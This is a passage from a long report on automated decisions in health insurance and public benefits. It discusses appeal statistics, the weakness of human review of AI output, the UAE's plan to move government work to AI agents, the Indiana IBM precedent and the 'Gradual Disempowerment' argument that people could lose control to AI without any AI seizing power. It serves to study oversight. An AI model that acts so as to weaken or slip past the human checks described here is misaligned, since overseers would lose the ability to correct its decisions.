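In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The judge did not decide whether the tool had caused wrongful denials. Patients have brought a similar case against Humana, another large insurer. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company's use of automation grew in the same period, though that does not prove that automation caused the increase.

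Congress is considering milder changes. On 2 December 2026 the House passed a bill that would standardise electronic prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage and require plans to disclose more about how they use prior authorization, according to News India Times' *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access*. The bill now goes to the Senate.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

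The families claim in their lawsuit that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, on the grounds that patients who appealed its denials usually won. People often infer an error rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole in the same way. In 2023, by KFF's count, insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests, or 6.4% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals.

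It does not follow that 82% of all denials were wrong. Out of 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 of those appeals succeeded. Nobody reviewed the other 883. If u is the share of those 883 that were wrong, and every successful appeal corrected a real mistake, the overall error rate is

(96 + 883u) ÷ 1,000.

Based on the appeal figures alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to 97.9%, if all of them were.

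Doctors are more likely to spend an hour on an appeal they expect to win, so appeals succeed more often than they would if every denial were appealed. But patients who are very ill, or who have nobody to help them, may not appeal even when their case is strong. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the denial was a mistake, since the doctor may have added a document that was missing from the original request.

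A random sample avoids most of these problems. In 2022 the health department's inspector general published a review of 250 prior authorization denials by the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, all from one week in June 2019. Expert reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 82%, but if the same rate applied to the 3.2 million denials in 2023, about 416,000 would have been wrong. The sample is too old to show how well current AI tools perform.

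## What a human reviewer adds to an automated decision

Many systems that carry out most of the steps in a decision count as assistive tools because a person has to sign it. In WISeR, for example, clinicians sign before a refusal. The signature protects the applicant only if the signer can change the result and sometimes does.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The health insurer Cigna has a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It lists tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for each, so it is closer to a rules engine than to modern AI. If a doctor bills for a test that doesn't match the patient's diagnosis, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to one of Cigna's own doctors. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds.

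According to internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50. The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors over the two months.

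Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. But the former executive who created PXDX told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, and another former executive said that Cigna used to pay those claims. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

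A doctor who spends a second on a claim can't notice when the list is wrong. The speed doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, because a denial is right whenever the list is right about the test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the file and found the test justified.

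Few patients appeal a denial, so a mistake that the first reviewer misses will usually stand. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. According to federal data cited by PBS, customers appealed about 0.2% of the 49 million denials that health insurers issued in 2021.

### What a reviewer needs in order to change the result

An agency can work out in advance how much time its reviewers will have:

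minutes per case = reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ cases.

If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and has 20 reviewers who each spend 1,500 hours reviewing them, they have 18 minutes per case. Five reviewers would have four and a half minutes. If claims triple in a recession, the 20 reviewers have six minutes per case. If it takes 30 minutes to read a file properly, the agency needs 34 reviewers to cover the original 100,000 decisions, or it has to leave some unreviewed.

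Reviewers also need the evidence behind the decision. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary was completely different from the original. She noticed because she read it and knew the case. A colleague who saw only the summary would have had nothing to compare it with, and the client might have received the wrong care plan. Michigan's fraud investigators had the case files, but they followed the same rules as the software, and the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in their cases.

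A reviewer must know the rules well enough to decide the case without help. Otherwise she can check little more than whether the software's explanation sounds reasonable. She also needs the authority to overrule the software, and overruling it should take no more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. If an agency lets staff accept a denial with one click but requires a written justification and a manager's approval to reverse it, it should expect staff to reverse fewer denials, including wrong ones.

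A field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg suggests that fear of blame can also change what officials do with AI advice. In 2013 and 2014, an algorithm predicted how long 3,183 newly registered job seekers would be out of work, and the 86 caseworkers saw the predictions for a random half of them. The canton wanted caseworkers to focus on people likely to stay unemployed for a long time. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) found that caseworkers instead put more effort into people with good prospects, for example by seeing them again sooner.

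Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting themselves, because a supervisor is more likely to blame the caseworker when someone with a good forecast stays unemployed. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than the alternatives they considered. They also cite research on bail in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations partly because it protected them from blame if a defendant reoffended. A benefits caseworker could face the same temptation, since she can blame the software for a wrongful denial it proposed, but is solely responsible if she overrules it and the claimant turns out to be ineligible.

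### How often people catch the AI's mistakes

In the most relevant recent experiment with language models, *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's SNAP rules. The caseworkers worked at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, where they help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but don't decide claims. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

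The chatbot helped on average, raising accuracy from 49% to 70%. But wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the share of correct answers was:

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% |

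The results on the easy questions are the most worrying, because most caseworkers could answer those questions without help, yet many still accepted a wrong suggestion. There were only four easy questions, though, so the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, and their agreement with it did not vary significantly with its quality. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and years of experience made little difference. Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem. The caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, so they trusted the chatbot too much when it was wrong and also rejected correct advice.

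The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the results measure how well people judge an answer from memory. A reviewer with the file, the policy manual and enough time might do considerably better.

But evidence attached to an answer can make people less critical. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered medical questions with 71% accuracy without a language model and 83% with one. When a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if the model gave no supporting citation, but only 35% if it did. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept good advice, so removing them would have a drawback. In a benefits agency, a denial that cites a regulation is easier to check, but the citation may also persuade a reviewer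 who never reads the regulation.

Some groups show much less automation bias than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on identification tasks. The cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the public. Similarly, Colorado's adjudicators rewrote most of the questions their AI tool drafted.

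Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly stuck to their own judgement when shown machine-generated risk scores. They meet in teams to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and the county randomly chose which teams would see a score from 1 to 20. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts covering 207 reports. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and explained away scores that conflicted with their own view. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

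This is the reverse of automation bias, but it doesn't prove that the oversight was good, because a team that ignores almost every score it disagrees with will ignore correct ones too. The tool was also new, and it gave the teams a number without an explanation. A language model gives reasons, which may be why the caseworkers in Los Angeles and the physicians were easier to sway, but these studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

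### When review makes results worse

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors correct 2,000 and leave 3,000. But they will also reverse some of the 95,000 correct decisions:

| Correct decisions wrongly reversed | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 950 | 3,950 |
| 2.1% | about 2,000 | about 5,000 |
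| 3% | 2,850 | 5,850 |

At 2.1%, the agency has paid for 100,000 reviews and has as many errors as before. In general, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

The more accurate the system, the harder it is for human review to reduce the total number of errors. If the system errs in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 40% of those errors, review adds more errors than it removes once reviewers wrongly reverse more than about 0.4% of correct decisions, or one in 250.

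The Los Angeles caseworkers fell far short of that. They answered correctly 19% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and incorrectly 27% of the time when it was right. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the system was wrong in more than about 59% of cases. Reviewers on the job should do better than these caseworkers, who were answering hard questions from memory, but an agency has to measure both rates to know. Counting the mistakes its reviewers caught doesn't show how often they changed correct decisions to wrong ones.

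Some errors do more harm than others, which a simple count of errors ignores. Suppose the 100,000 decisions are all denials, a wrongful denial does $5,000 of harm, and a payment to an ineligible person costs $2,000. Reviewers who catch 40% of the wrongful denials prevent $10 million of harm. If they also reverse 3% of the correct denials, that costs $5.7 million, and the reviews themselves cost $4 million at $40 each. The net benefit is $300,000, even though the total number of errors has risen. On the same figures, reviewing approvals would be much less worthwhile, which is another reason to concentrate reviewers on denials.

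### Green's argument against oversight rules

Legislators often respond to worries about government algorithms by requiring human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that do this, focusing on whether they work. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

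He first claims that people can't do what the rules expect of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the result worse. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. The task is also contradictory, since an agency buys an algorithm because it outperforms the staff and then asks the same staff to correct it.

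Second, he claims that an oversight rule that doesn't work is harmful because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics attacked it, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. Such a rule also gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The police chief blamed a bad investigation, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

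Green concludes that officials who don't trust a system to work without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it. He would require an agency to justify the system in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

The second claim fits the Cigna case well. The doctors' signatures let the company argue that it met the requirement for medical review, and a former official said the company's lawyers had approved the arrangement. The first claim is harder to apply to benefits, because much of Green's evidence comes from judges and police officers using risk scores or face matches. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, but a caseworker can open a pay slip and see whether the software read the income correctly. Reviewers are most useful when they can get facts the software didn't have, as Australia's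 compliance officers did before Robodebt.

Even weak review may be better than none. In the example above, reviewers who catch only 40% of errors still spare 2,000 people a wrong decision, provided they make few mistakes of their own. But nobody can know how many mistakes reviewers make without testing them, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

### Ways to make review work better

An agency could have its staff review fewer cases more carefully. Suppose five reviewers split 100,000 decisions, 5,000 of them wrong, and spend four and a half minutes on each. If they catch 40% of the errors and wrongly reverse 2% of the correct decisions, 4,900 errors remain. If the agency can instead pick out the 20,000 riskiest decisions, which contain 3,500 of the errors, the reviewers can spend 22 minutes on each in about the same total time. That leaves 3,930 errors if they are no more accurate than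 before, and 2,880 if the extra time lets them catch 70% of the errors they see.

The gain from review depends on knowing where the errors are. In this example, 1,500 of them are among the 80,000 decisions that nobody reviews. If the system has high confidence in wrong decisions, its worst mistakes will be there too. The agency therefore also needs to check a random sample of those 80,000 decisions.

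*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested selective review in fact-checking by having people rate only the claims on which an AI had low confidence. When they saw the AI's verdict, they did better if it was right and worse if it was wrong, with no overall gain. When they saw only the evidence it had gathered, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on claims the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had got wrong. A benefits agency could similarly have software collect the pay slips and the relevant rule for a reviewer without showing its proposed decision.

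The agency could also have the reviewer record a decision before seeing the AI's. Green lists this among the more promising ideas. It shows what the reviewer thinks independently, and the agency can look closely at cases where the two disagree. But it saves little labour, since the reviewer has to do the whole job first, so it probably makes most sense for complicated denials or a sample of cases. Bad advice can also still sway the reviewer. Physicians whose own answer was right switched to the model's wrong answer about a third of the time.

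Agencies can also watch how often reviewers overrule the software. If they almost never do, either the software is nearly perfect or nobody is checking, and a small independent audit can show which. A moderate rate is harder to interpret. If 5,000 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers who catch 40% of the errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions will overrule 2,950, about as many as reviewers who catch no errors but wrongly reverse 3.1% of the correct decisions. A minimum overrule rate would be a bad target because staff could meet it by reversing decisions at random.

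Reversals on appeal are another warning. ProPublica reported that, according to the chair of a congressional committee that investigated Cigna, members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80% of those appeals. About 16 of every 100 denials therefore passed Cigna's first review but were overturned on appeal.

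## Handing over a whole agency: plans, precedents and taking it back

No government is known to have handed an entire benefits agency to AI, but on 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency, quotes him as saying the agents are for "autonomous execution and decision-making".

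### The UAE's targets

Ministers have a strong reason to comply, because the government will assess them on how quickly they adopt the technology. In May the Cabinet chose the first services to convert and told each minister to lead a team for the purpose, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. On 25 November it approved a full strategy. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the main targets:

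- move 50% of operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI"
- cut the time that government operations take by at least 50%
- improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%
- keep at least 90% of the AI systems on secure government infrastructure
- train 80,000 federal employees

The accuracy target needs a definition. An agency that gets 83% of its decisions right can't raise that figure by 90%, because the result would be 158%. If the target means 90% fewer errors, the agency would have to cut its error rate from 17% to 1.7%, which would be a remarkable achievement. None of the five targets covers wrongful refusals or appeals, so a ministry could meet the speed target by refusing people faster.

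The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a platform where ministries can build, run and share agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that two days later the government named the first 17 AI partners that will contribute technology to it.

Little of this is in use yet. In September Sheikh Mohammed unveiled the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse proposals and recommend decisions to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). It is an assistive tool by this report's definitions, though its users are unusually powerful. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* reports that the government also introduced some early agents for public services at a retreat for ministers, but gives no results.

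The project's first product for the public is Mira, an agent that people will talk to instead of searching government websites. It becomes available in March 2027, and officials expect it to offer every government service by the end of that year (Khaleej Times, *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027*, 2026). In a demonstration at the launch, a father asked Mira to check his family's passports before a trip. It found that one child's passport had expired and filed the renewal, then renewed the father's identity card and issued a residency visa for the family's driver (Khaleej Times, *From passports to grades to doctor visits, Mira will handle it all*, 2026).

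Much of what Mira does there is the applicant's work, such as noticing a deadline, finding the right form and filling it in. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) explains that some procedures will still need the user's approval or action by the relevant ministry. Renewing a passport also involves few disputed facts, so Mira is little guide to how the UAE would handle a claim like the warehouse worker's, where somebody has to decide who belongs to the household and which month's wages count.

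### What "50%" could mean

In April Sheikh Mohammed wrote that AI "is no longer a tool" and that it "analyses, decides, executes", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that officials launched part of the project in August under the principle "human leads, AI enables". The April wording describes delegation, while the August wording describes assistance. A ministry could satisfy November's wording, "supported by Agentic AI", by delegating work to AI or by using it to assist staff. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the November strategy one for "assistive AI", although that may be due to translation, since WAM uses "agentic" throughout.

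It also matters whether the government counts services or transactions. Its apps offer 1,633 digital services, and people completed more than 308 million digital transactions in the past year. If the target is half of the services, officials could meet it by converting the 817 or so that people use least, which would change very few transactions, or the busiest 817, which might cover nearly all of them.

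Neither count shows who makes the decisions. Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year, with AI drafting every letter and caseworkers making every decision. The agency could report that AI supports 100% of its claims, although it has automated no decisions. Now suppose the agency uses AI only for the 10,000 claims with conflicting evidence, and AI decides them alone. The agency would report 10%, but it would have delegated its hardest judgements. A more useful figure would be the share of adverse decisions that take effect without an official considering the case.

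Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones with many users. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. His reading fits what the government has shown so far. But the April wording still stands, and ministers whose careers depend on fast adoption may well choose the more ambitious meaning.

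### Abu Dhabi and Albania

Abu Dhabi has its own programme and wants to be the first government to use AI across all its core services by 2027. In October 2025 it presented TAMM AutoGov as the world's first AI public servant. *Abu Dhabi unveils world’s first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025* (Lacsina, 2025) describes it as a feature of the emirate's services app that automatically renews licences, pays bills and books medical appointments. Users choose how much it may do for them. It is closer to a direct debit than to a public servant, because it carries out residents' standing instructions and doesn't judge anyone's claim.

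Albania made a bolder announcement but has delivered less. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping people use the government's online portal, and said it would work on public procurement. Rama promised tenders completely free of corruption, but also said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella (El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026)). A year later the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and her colleagues had only just finished drafting the technical specifications (ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026)). In October 2026 the economy minister said procurement would begin using AI that autumn (Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026)).

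Prosecutors have charged the director of the agency that built Diella over rigged tenders. There is no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme, but the case weakens the argument that software can't be corrupt because it has no relatives or friends, since the people who build and run it have both. Kayser-Bril warned in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* (2025) that a system nobody can audit would make it easier to favour a bidder without leaving a trace. Rama appears to have accepted part of this criticism. When he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, in November 2026, he said people would be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

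### The case for full delegation

The UAE and Albania show that leaders sometimes promise more than they deliver, but that is no argument against the idea. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, and colleagues make a serious case for it in their 2025 white paper *The Agentic State*. They want AI agents to do much of government's daily work while officials set the goals and limits and supervise the results. Applied to a benefits agency, their case has five main parts.

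Assistive tools often speed up one step, but cases still queue for a worker. Connecticut's SNAP bot finished its step fairly quickly, and cases then waited about eight days for a worker. An agency can remove that delay only by hiring more workers or by letting some cases go through without a worker.

In human-run agencies, a claimant's treatment depends partly on who handles her file and where she lives. A single AI system could treat similar cases the same way, and an agency that found a mistake could correct it everywhere on the same day.

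**Round-the-clock service.** An agent could hold a SNAP interview at 11 at night, in the applicant's own language and without a queue.

During the 2020 crisis, unemployment agencies couldn't hire and train adjudicators fast enough. An agency with enough computing power could run thousands of extra copies of an AI agent within hours.

**Benefits without an application.** Governments often already have the information that shows someone qualifies for a benefit. If the mother's SNAP file lists her son and her wages, an agent could notice that he qualifies for Medicaid and enrol him before she asks. People who don't know about a benefit, or find the form too daunting, would gain the most. Since 2019, Estonia has automatically offered family benefits to parents who register a birth, and they only have to accept.

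Advocates can add that human reviewers introduce errors too, and that waiting for a perfect system leaves people with the flawed one they have now.

Even if agents are reliable enough to deliver all this, an agency could get most of these advantages without delegating everything. AI could approve clear claims at any hour, enrol people from existing records and handle surges in claims, while caseworkers made every decision to refuse a claim. Estonia's family benefits work without an AI agent deciding anything difficult. Consistency is the only advantage that clearly favours handing over refusals too. An advocate of full delegation could fairly reply that people with the most complicated lives would then wait longest. But an agent could shorten their wait by collecting their evidence before a caseworker decides.

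### Indiana's contract with IBM

The closest precedent for handing over a benefits agency is Indiana's 2006 contract with a group of companies led by IBM, which involved no AI in the modern sense. The contract was for ten years and was worth about $1.3 billion by most accounts. The companies took over much of the work on claims for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives cash to poor families with children. The Nation describes a plan in which people would apply online, fax their documents and have an interview with a private call-centre worker, instead of applying in person at a county welfare office.

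Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists the burdens this created for applicants: long waits on the phone, having to submit all their documents again, and a "zero-tolerance policy for errors". One missing pay slip could have ended the warehouse worker's benefits, whereas a local caseworker might have called her about it.

The new system reached about two-thirds of Indiana's counties, so the remaining counties show what would probably have happened without it. That comparison is essential because the rollout overlapped with the 2008 recession, when more people needed help. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used linked records on nearly three million recipients and found that one year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in TANF and 4% in Medicaid. The declines differed largely because benefits were harder to renew in some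 programmes than in others.

Wu's conference summary of *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* adds that poorer counties had larger declines. The system mainly deterred new applicants with less need, but the existing recipients it removed were mainly those with more need. These effects partly cancel out, so an official who looked only at the average recipient could have missed them.

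The study doesn't show how many of the people who lost benefits still qualified. But those who lost benefits were needier than the rest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the companies had mostly removed people who should never have been enrolled.

Governor Mitch Daniels, who had announced the contract, cancelled it in 2009, and the state and IBM sued each other in a case that took about ten years. In 2012 the trial judge ruled that IBM's poor performance was not a material breach, meaning one serious enough to count as breaking the contract, and rejected the state's entire $400 million claim. Law360 (2012) reports both sides' reactions. IBM had blamed the recession and the 2008 floods for some of its problems, but Indiana's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the breach was material, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*.

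A year later another judge awarded the state $128 million. The state still owed IBM nearly $50 million in fees, so when the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2019, IBM had to pay a little under $80 million, based on the figures in Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019). One justice partly dissented, challenging the view that the state's more expensive "Hybrid" replacement for IBM's system was essentially what the contract had required (Indiana Courts, 2019).

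### How far the Indiana comparison goes

Much of the damage in Indiana came from rules and management, which could cause the same damage in an agency run by AI. A policy of closing a case over one missing paper is just as harsh when software applies it, and software would apply it every time. In its defence, IBM blamed a recession for its failures, but a recession is when a benefits agency matters most. A contract for AI services would therefore have to state what the supplier owes when claims surge.

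The comparison is weaker for problems that arose because staff couldn't keep up. Current AI could answer every call at once, read a badly faxed pay slip and tell the applicant straight away which page was missing. That might remove the long waits and much of the lost paperwork. Wu and Meyer measured the effect of all the changes together, so their results can't show how much enrolment would still fall if an agency kept the remote system but fixed the problems with phones and documents.

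Taking the work back from AI would probably be harder than taking it back from contractors. Indiana's contractors employed people to conduct interviews, so many people in the industry still knew how to do the job when the contract ended. About a third of the counties had never switched, which left the state with working offices to learn from. An agency that had delegated everything to AI might have no such people or offices to draw on.

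According to Wu's summary, the fall in Medicaid enrolment largely persisted after the state dismantled IBM's system. Some people who lose coverage, or hear that applying is hopeless, don't apply even after the process improves.

### Why handing over is hard to undo

CBPP, which opposes the staffing cuts at the US Social Security Administration, published *In Case You Missed It* in June 2026. It reports that the agency had lost more than 8,000 workers, its largest one-year reduction on record. The Trump administration chose to make these cuts, so they don't show AI replacing anyone. But they came as the agency began relying on an AI agent to answer its phones. If the AI proves inadequate, fewer experienced staff will be left to take back the calls.

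New staff have to learn from existing staff, which makes rebuilding slow. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train three recruits at a time, and a recruit needs six months before she can train others. The workforce can then grow fourfold every six months, so after n rounds an agency that starts with S experienced caseworkers has

S × 4ⁿ.

An agency that needs 1,000 caseworkers and has kept 100 can reach that number in two rounds of training, or one year. If it has kept only ten, it needs four rounds, or two years. If it has kept none, it has no one to train new staff and must start again from manuals and outside help. These figures are optimistic, because caseworkers process fewer claims while they are training others, as California found in the pandemic. Still, keeping even a small group of practising caseworkers seems an inexpensive way to guard against a much longer recovery.

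Staff who leave take knowledge that isn't in any manual, such as the questions in Colorado adjudicators' own spreadsheets or where to look for a missing marker in Tennessee's Medicaid data. The remaining staff can also lose their skills if they handle only exceptions instead of deciding ordinary claims.

AI could reduce part of this problem. An agency loses what a caseworker knows when she retires, but an AI system can log every fact it considered and every step it took. Those logs could be a better guide for a successor than anything a human-run agency leaves behind, provided the agency owned them and had someone who could understand them.

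Often a supplier holds much of what the agency would need to take the work back. Tennessee relies on Deloitte to maintain its eligibility system and can't easily move its rules elsewhere. Another company can at least read the code of a rules engine. An agency that uses a language model may depend on one company's model for its decisions, and a replacement given the same instructions may produce different results in borderline cases.

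The UAE keeps 90% of its AI systems on secure government infrastructure, which makes it harder for a supplier to switch them off, and works with 17 partners, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. Even with these precautions, ministries may be unable to repair or replace a system by themselves. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services among the nine companies that will teach federal employees to use AI agents. Staff who learn from a company that sells AI may become good at using its products but still be unable to judge when to stop using them.

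Reversing course also requires officials who want to do it. Daniels cancelled a contract he had promoted, which led to a decade in court. UAE ministers would find it harder to admit failure, since the government grades them on adoption. In any country, the government will soon spend the savings from a smaller staff elsewhere, and the finance ministry will resist paying to rehire people for work that software appears to be doing.

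### Would an agency that needs no people still serve them?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this concern from single agencies to whole societies in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future through many separate decisions that each look sensible, even if no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats people badly enough may face strikes, lost revenue or staff who refuse to carry out its orders. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, competition will push governments and companies to use it, and people will lose the influence that came from being needed. These losses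 reinforce one another, because people with less economic power have less say in politics, and a state that depends on them less has less reason to protect their economic position. The paper compares this with countries that live on oil, whose rulers often depend little on taxing their citizens and sometimes give them little say.

Michigan's unemployment agency is a small example of how people can lose power without anyone planning it. The agency used software to replace staff who were reluctant to find fraud. That reluctance had protected claimants, although no law required it, and they lost this protection when the staff were replaced.

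The most obvious objection also comes from benefits agencies, which already pay large sums to people whose work the state doesn't need. Social Security supports retired and disabled people generously by the standards of US programmes, largely because they vote and because other citizens expect to need the same help one day. Political rights can therefore protect people who have no economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live in a society that still depends on their children's work, and that nobody has seen how well voting protects people when hardly anyone's work is needed. That answer is reasonable, but it also means there is no direct evidence for their prediction.

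Critics can also point to Australia, where officials went ahead with Robodebt despite their own lawyers' doubts. If people inside the system are such an unreliable check, removing them does less harm than the argument assumes. An AI system could even be a better check if its designers made it report unlawful instructions to an ombudsman or a court. But governments would have to choose to build it that way, and a government that found its own staff too reluctant would have little reason to.

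A third objection is that oil wealth doesn't determine how a state treats its people. Norway is a rich oil producer and a strong democracy, and its institutions were well established before the oil money arrived. If the same is true of AI, a country that secures appeal rights, public audits and independent courts before it hands its agencies to AI has a better chance of keeping these protections than one that tries to add them afterwards.

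The argument is therefore a weak reason for any one agency to avoid AI, because the effect it describes depends on AI replacing people throughout the economy and the state. A county that automates its SNAP renewals hardly changes how much the government needs its citizens. But it does change who can notice a problem and refuse to continue, and if enough agencies do the same, there may be nobody left inside the government who can do so.

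## How well current AI agents could run a benefits agency

The strongest AI agents of late 2026 can do a skilled programmer's day of work without help. To run a benefits agency, they would also have to give the same answer to two families with the same facts, and follow written policy even when a claimant begs for an exception. They would have to change the right record in a live system without altering others, and recognise cases they shouldn't decide. The UAE's plan assumes that agents can do all this, or soon will be able to.

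Nobody has directly tested how well AI agents could run a benefits agency. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,304 papers on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. It found no benchmark that uses realistic public-sector tasks, links them into whole processes, and reports cost and fairness as well as accuracy. The closest evidence comes from one test on SNAP rules and from similar kinds of work, such as customer service at a bank.

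### How errors add up over a case

Suppose an agent needs 12 steps to settle the warehouse worker's claim, from reading her pay slips to sending the notice, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all 12 right is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886,

or about 89%. An agency with 100,000 claims a year would make at least one error in about 11,400 of them. Small differences in the success rate matter a great deal, especially in long cases:

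| Success rate per step | Error-free cases, 12 steps | Error-free cases, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 69% | 40% |
| 99% | 89% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

In practice the steps aren't independent, because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases. Suppose 90% of claims are simple and the agent gets 99.9% of their steps right. If its overall average is still 99%, it must get only about 91% of the steps right in the difficult claims. Then 92% of all 12-step claims finish without an error, compared with 89% if the steps were independent. But only 32% of the difficult claims do, and many difficult claims will come from people with irregular work or complicated households.

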